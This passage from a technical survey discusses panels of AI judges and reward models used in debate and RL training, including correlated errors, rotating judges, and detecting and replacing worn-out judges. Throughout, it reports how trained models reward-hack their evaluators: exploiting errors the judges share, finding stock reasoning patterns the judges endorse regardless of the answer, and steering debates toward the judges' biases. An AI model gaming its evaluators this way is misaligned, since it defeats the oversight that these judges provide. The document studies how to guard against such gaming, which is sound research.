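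*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a more cautious conclusion using mostly human-labelled data. For each task and model size, the team made 25 reward models by pretraining five with different seeds and fine-tuning each five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about the outputs of a language model that had been optimised against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. For two summarisation and dialogue tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

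Ensembles of five reward models beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But errors common to all five members remained. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became too short, summaries optimised for quality became too long, and a chat assistant overused formulaic layouts.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum of the reward models' scores worked worse than the other ways of combining them, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues. The source of the labels may explain part of the difference. When reward models are trained to imitate a gold model, many of their errors depend on the random seed, and taking the minimum can filter those out. Human preferences may contain biases that every reward model learns, which taking the minimum would not remove.

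Taking the minimum also requires the judges' scores to be on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another, so adding two points to its score for every answer to a question would not change any preference. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulled the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The problem is milder for judges that give probabilities, but if one judge is much stricter than the rest, it sets the minimum almost every time and the others rarely affect the score.

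### How many judges a panel is worth

The effective number of judges measures how much independent evidence a panel provides. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average error then has variance

(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

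effective number = m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The panel is worth n judges when r = 0 and one judge when r = 1. As the panel grows, its value approaches a ceiling of 1/r judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

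9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

judges. However many similar models Kohli added, the panel could never be worth more than about 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The first five already provided 1.96.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagreed on. In some of the shared errors, the models may therefore have given an answer that a large minority of annotators also chose.

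*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Its main set had ten judges, using five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

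The effective number describes the noise in an average and doesn't predict which panel will be most accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel had an effective number of 3.83 judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a second benchmark, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy as well as correlation.

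### Whether different model families make different mistakes

The evidence conflicts on whether choosing judges from different model families makes their errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product descriptions, using three prompts each. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. For the same number of judges, varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

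Hossain and colleagues had also predicted, before their experiment, that correlations would be higher within families than across them. On their main benchmark, correlations were instead 0.078 lower within families. On another, UltraFeedback, they were 0.19 higher.

In both studies, "the same family" meant one model with different prompts. The prompts for the product descriptions all asked for the same three-way label, while Hossain and colleagues' prompts asked for either a direct choice or a rating of each response. A model may make different mistakes when it rates than when it chooses, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompts gave opposite results on the two benchmarks. Even judges from different families made errors with a correlation of 0.34 in the product study, which limits any panel to about three effective judges. It's safer to measure correlations on labelled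 debates than to assume that judges from different developers are independent.

Results also differ on whether a panel beats its best member. Scarinci and colleagues report 95.2% for all 21 judges and 92.1% for the best one. But apart from a small audit, experts checked only the original labels that the panel disagreed with, so the reference labels somewhat favour the panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, the best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. When one judge is clearly better than the others, giving every judge an equal vote can waste its advantage.

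### Panels that judge debates

Carro and colleagues tested panels on actual debates but did not train the debaters. The accuracy of a majority vote among human judges rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards, and weighting votes by confidence gave a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting. In the pooled data that supplied the votes, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so plain voting added about one point and weighted voting about four.

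Panels of models gained little. Majority voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 53.8% with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Copies of one model mostly repeat each other's errors. The researchers had also instructed some judges in every panel to begin with a false belief (one or two out of three, or three or four out of seven).

Letting the judges talk to each other could reduce accuracy. When three copies of a model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus wasn't required, a judge who disagreed with all the others gave up a correct view 25.8% of the time and a wrong view 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the gain. Separate votes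 are the safer default, and researchers can also use them to calculate how correlated the judges' errors are.

Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute proposes juries of people as a partial remedy for judge hacking, but warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that a jury can amplify a bias its members share. Suppose debaters find a type of question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time. Even if the jurors' errors on individual questions are independent, a majority vote of three jurors is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 27% of the time. Debaters have an incentive to steer arguments towards such questions.

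Training can therefore make a panel less useful. A trick that fools one judge in nine earns little reward under most rules, while one that fools all nine earns the full reward. Debaters trained against the panel should learn to exploit the errors its judges share, which would raise r and lower the effective number of judges. An estimate of that number made before training is probably too high, so researchers should recalculate it on labelled transcripts from recent checkpoints.

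### Four evaluators and a collapse

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts, January 2026) is the most direct test of training with a small panel of judges. They trained a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics, with no critic. Each of four evaluators read a solution and gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of those probabilities.

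The reward curve was smoother with a panel of evaluators than with one, but the panel did not meaningfully delay the collapse in accuracy, which still came late in training while the reward kept rising. The model found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed regardless of the answer.

Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule because one very low score sharply lowers the result. If three evaluators give 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but the average logarithm is the same as if all four had given 0.29. The model still won under this rule.

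However, only three of the four evaluators were frozen (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). The fourth was the model being trained, so its judgement could change with every update, and it may have become more lenient towards its own solutions. We therefore can't infer from this result how four frozen judges would have performed, with or without a critic. Some evidence suggests that the changing evaluator wasn't the whole problem. Rentschler and Roberts saw little difference between a live and a frozen copy of Qwen in shorter runs with one evaluator, and accuracy also peaked and then declined when frozen SmolLM3 was the only evaluator.

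Showing the evaluator some correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator could see the correct answer on 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly at 1%. Rentschler and Roberts tested this with the model evaluating itself, not with the panel of four, so the effect of combining the two remedies is unknown.

One possible reason 1% was enough is that the algorithm compared each reward with the average for the same prompt but didn't rescale the differences. Late in a hacked run, an unlabelled prompt might produce probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, whose logarithms differ by 0.04. On a labelled prompt, a correct answer might get 0.95 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference of 4.6. Each labelled prompt would then have about 100 times as much effect on the model. An algorithm that rescales rewards within each group, as standard GRPO does, would remove most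 of this advantage and might need more labels.

### Rotating judges

Instead of paying every judge to read every transcript, researchers can draw one at random each time. If n judges would give a transcript scores s₁ to sₙ, and each is equally likely to be drawn, then

expected reward = (1/n)s₁ + (1/n)s₂ + … + (1/n)sₙ = mean score

Basic reinforcement learning changes the model in proportion to the reward, so the expected update is also the same as with averaging. In the table of invented scores, the trick that fools only judge A earns 1.0, 0.3 or 0.2, depending on which judge is drawn, and 0.5 on average. In this basic form, rotation gives debaters the same incentives as averaging, but it uses fewer judge calls and adds noise.

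Those incentives can still be better than with one judge. In an earlier example, a single judge wrongly rewarded about 4.6 responses per training step for one trick. If only one judge in three rewards it, the figure drops to about 1.5. In Lyu and colleagues' single-model runs, no pattern spread if it had fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step. The threshold will differ in debate, but some tricks might be rewarded too rarely to spread. A trick that all the judges wrongly reward spreads as fast as before.

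Rotating judges and averaging their scores are not equivalent when the algorithm does something other than add up rewards. Taking the minimum requires every judge's score, so drawing a single judge can't reproduce it. Many single draws average out to the mean, which is 0.5 for the trick that fools judge A, while the minimum is 0.2.

Rescaling rewards within a group also breaks the equivalence. If a proposer writes two answers, X and Y, one judge might score them 0.9 and 0.8, and another 0.2 and 0.6. Their mean scores are 0.55 and 0.70, so averaging favours Y. With rotation, GRPO turns the first judge's scores into +1 for X and −1 for Y, and the second judge's into −1 and +1. The judge with a slight preference now has as much influence as the judge with a strong one, so over many draws the rescaled scores cancel and the model learns nothing about which answer is better.

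The same judge should score all the answers in such a group. Otherwise an answer can score higher because its judge was lenient. Debaters also shouldn't know which judge they will face, or they can learn a separate trick for each.

Debaters also adapt to a judge during a long block of training with it. If judge A gives the rewards for 100 steps and judge B for the next 100, debaters can learn to exploit A's weaknesses, switch to B's, and then relearn A's when A returns. The final checkpoint will be best adapted to whichever judge came last. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning exploit, another took over only 10 or 20 steps later, so even fairly short blocks may leave enough time to exploit each judge.

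There seems to be no published test of rotating judges in debate training. The closest experiment, again in single-model training, varies the criteria that one judge applies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, dropping the same ones for every answer to a given question. A stronger judge from another model family scored the models on separate benchmarks.

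Dropping half the criteria reduced the decline in the stronger judge's score but didn't stop it. For the largest model on science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. The average score late in training was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without. On medical questions the gain was only two points, and the smallest model gained nothing there.

Before rescaling, dropout only multiplies each answer's expected advantage by a constant, so the benefit must come from something else. Yang and colleagues suggest that it comes from the noise dropout adds, because an answer that satisfies one criterion by a trick gets an erratic reward, while an answer that is better in many ways gets a steady one. They offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If it's right, rotating judges might do slightly more than averaging them, but the experiment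 used the same judge throughout.

The method of removing near-duplicate criteria as a block can also be applied to judges. If three criteria cover roughly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a block raises that to 50%. Similarly, in a rotation of three similar judges and one different judge, debaters face judges with the same weaknesses three times out of four. Researchers could group judges by their shared errors, draw a group, and then draw a judge from it.

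### Rotation when comparing checkpoints

Rotation can also make a reference panel cheaper to run, but if judges are assigned at random, one checkpoint may get more of the lenient judges than another. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assigning judges in a fixed cycle, so that each judge scores the same number of outputs. The paper models each judge as having a constant offset from the panel's average, and these offsets cancel over a balanced cycle.

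They tested this by ranking five chatbots with five judges, and compared each ranking based on fewer judge calls with the one from the full data. With five judge calls per question, a single judge put the wrong chatbot first 51% of the time. The error rate was 33% with random assignment, 27% when all five judges scored one output, and 20% with the cycle. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the five models, tied for first when it was the judge, though the panel ranked it last. A reference judge from the debaters' own model family could be similarly biased, though a bias that was the same for all checkpoints would cancel out when comparing them.

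In debate, balancing the rotation of judges matters less as the number of transcripts grows. If three judges accept 60%, 70% and 80% of answers, randomly assigning them to 300 debates adds an error of only about half a percentage point to a checkpoint's score. Having the same judge score the same question at every checkpoint removes this error and some of the noise from the questions. But no schedule removes a bias that all the judges share, or one that changes as the debaters change.

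### When a judge is worn out

A training judge is worn out when higher scores from it no longer mean better answers. The clearest sign is a stronger judge's scores falling while the training judge's keep rising, because a fixed bias in either judge can't cause that divergence. When Yang and colleagues trained on medical questions without dropout, the benchmark score from the training judge rose to 72%, while the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

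They also tracked the share of criteria that the training judge marked as satisfied but the stronger judge rejected. In debate, the equivalent is the share of answers that only the training judge accepts. Other signs are outputs that become more alike and rewards so close to the maximum that good and bad answers receive the same reward. Late in that medical run, the average training reward was 98%.

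All of these are reasons to label some recent answers, since the stronger judge may itself have become less accurate. Researchers should set the replacement rule before the run, so that they don't switch judges whenever the results disappoint them. For instance, they might pause training and label 150 recent answers if the held-out judge's score falls at three checkpoints in a row while the reward rises. They would then replace the training judge if its Youden's J had fallen by half. With about 75 correct and 75 wrong answers, J has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so chance would be unlikely to explain a fall from 0.70 to 0.35.

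### Retraining the judge or choosing a fresh one

Retraining the old judge on recent debates targets the tricks that debaters have learned. It also helps when unfamiliar arguments have made the judge less accurate, even if the debaters aren't exploiting it. The retrained judge may keep much of its old behaviour, so its scoring scale may shift less than if a different model replaced it. Gao and colleagues' formulas predict a gain from updating a reward model in stages.

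The main disadvantage is the need for correct labels on recent debates, because such labels are scarce for the questions that matter most. With a small labelled set, the judge can also learn to handle the examples without losing the underlying weakness. Wahi describes a similar problem with a prompt that matched far more of the scores used to tune it than of the remaining scores. If most of the recent answers are wrong, the judge may learn to reject everything, as some trained judges in the image experiment apparently did.

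A new frozen judge needs labels only for testing. If its errors differ from the old judge's, many of the debaters' tricks will stop working at once. But models from different developers can make the same errors, as the correlations between leading models' errors show. The test should therefore include the old judge's recent mistakes, and an ordinary sample to check that the new judge isn't simply stricter.

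The held-out judge is an appealing replacement because researchers already know how it scores these debaters. They need another held-out judge before the switch, because a judge that supplies the reward is no longer held out.

Retraining the judge makes more sense than replacing it when the transcripts show a few recognisable tricks and labels are available. If the judge fails in many unrelated ways, or can't follow the debates at all, a stronger new judge is the better choice. Either way, researchers should test the new judge, freeze it and start a new series of scores.

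Developers who replace the judge may also need to go back to an earlier checkpoint. If nearly every solution contains a trick that the new judge rejects, the solutions all get about the same low reward and the proposer has little to learn from. Restarting from a checkpoint where the two judges still broadly agreed avoids this, but means repeating some training.

### Connecting the old scores to the new ones

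A bridge set is a collection of transcripts that both the old and the new judge score, so that researchers can compare the two scales. Suppose the old judge scores checkpoint 300 at 0.74, and its replacement scores checkpoint 600 at 0.71. The debaters appear to have got worse by 0.03.

The bridge set contains transcripts from checkpoint 300, which the new judge scores at 0.68. Changing the judge therefore lowered the score by 0.06 before any further training. On the new judge's scale, the debaters then improved by 0.03, from 0.68 to 0.71.

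It's tempting to add the 0.06 back and report checkpoint 600 as 0.77 on the old scale. This assumes that the old judge would score every checkpoint 0.06 higher than the new one, and that assumption fails if the debaters had overfitted to the old judge. Suppose the bridge set also includes transcripts from before training:

| | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 300 | Checkpoint 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.55 | 0.74 | not scored |
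| New judge | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.06 | unknown |

The old judge's scores were 0.02 higher than the new judge's at the start. The gap grew by another 0.04 during training, perhaps because the debaters learned tricks that worked only on the old judge. After the switch, those tricks no longer earn reward, so the debaters may use them less. If the gap shrinks back to 0.02 by checkpoint 600, the old judge would give that checkpoint 0.73, slightly less than it gave checkpoint 300, even though the new judge's score would have risen.

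The difference between the old and new judges' scores can grow without overfitting, because the scores of the judge with the higher Youden's J rise more when the proposer really improves. If J is 0.7 for the old judge and 0.5 for the new one, a 20-point rise in proposer accuracy widens the difference by 0.04. Only labelled answers from both checkpoints can distinguish this effect from hacking.

A bridge set should therefore cover several checkpoints, with transcripts chosen at random from each. Picking mostly hard cases would distort the comparison, as it would with anchor transcripts for people. Nobody should use the set to tune the new judge, because the two judges would then agree more on the bridge set than elsewhere.

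If the old transcripts are available, the new judge can rescore all of them, so that every score is on one scale and none needs converting. If researchers still have the old judge, they can also run it on later checkpoints to see whether the old tricks become less common. A small bridge set is mainly useful when rescoring everything would cost too much, as it usually would with a human panel.

The gain of 0.03 could be chance if the question set is small. If the new judge gives one verdict on each of 400 questions, and 12% of its verdicts change between checkpoints 300 and 600, the gain has a standard error of about 0.017. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.011.

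Even a statistically significant gain may not mean better debating. At checkpoint 300 the debaters had never trained against the new judge, so the 0.68 it gave them was a held-out score. By checkpoint 600 they had trained against it for 300 steps, and some of the 0.03 gain may come from exploiting its weaknesses. To check, researchers need to score both checkpoints with another judge that has never supplied the reward, or label a sample of answers from each.
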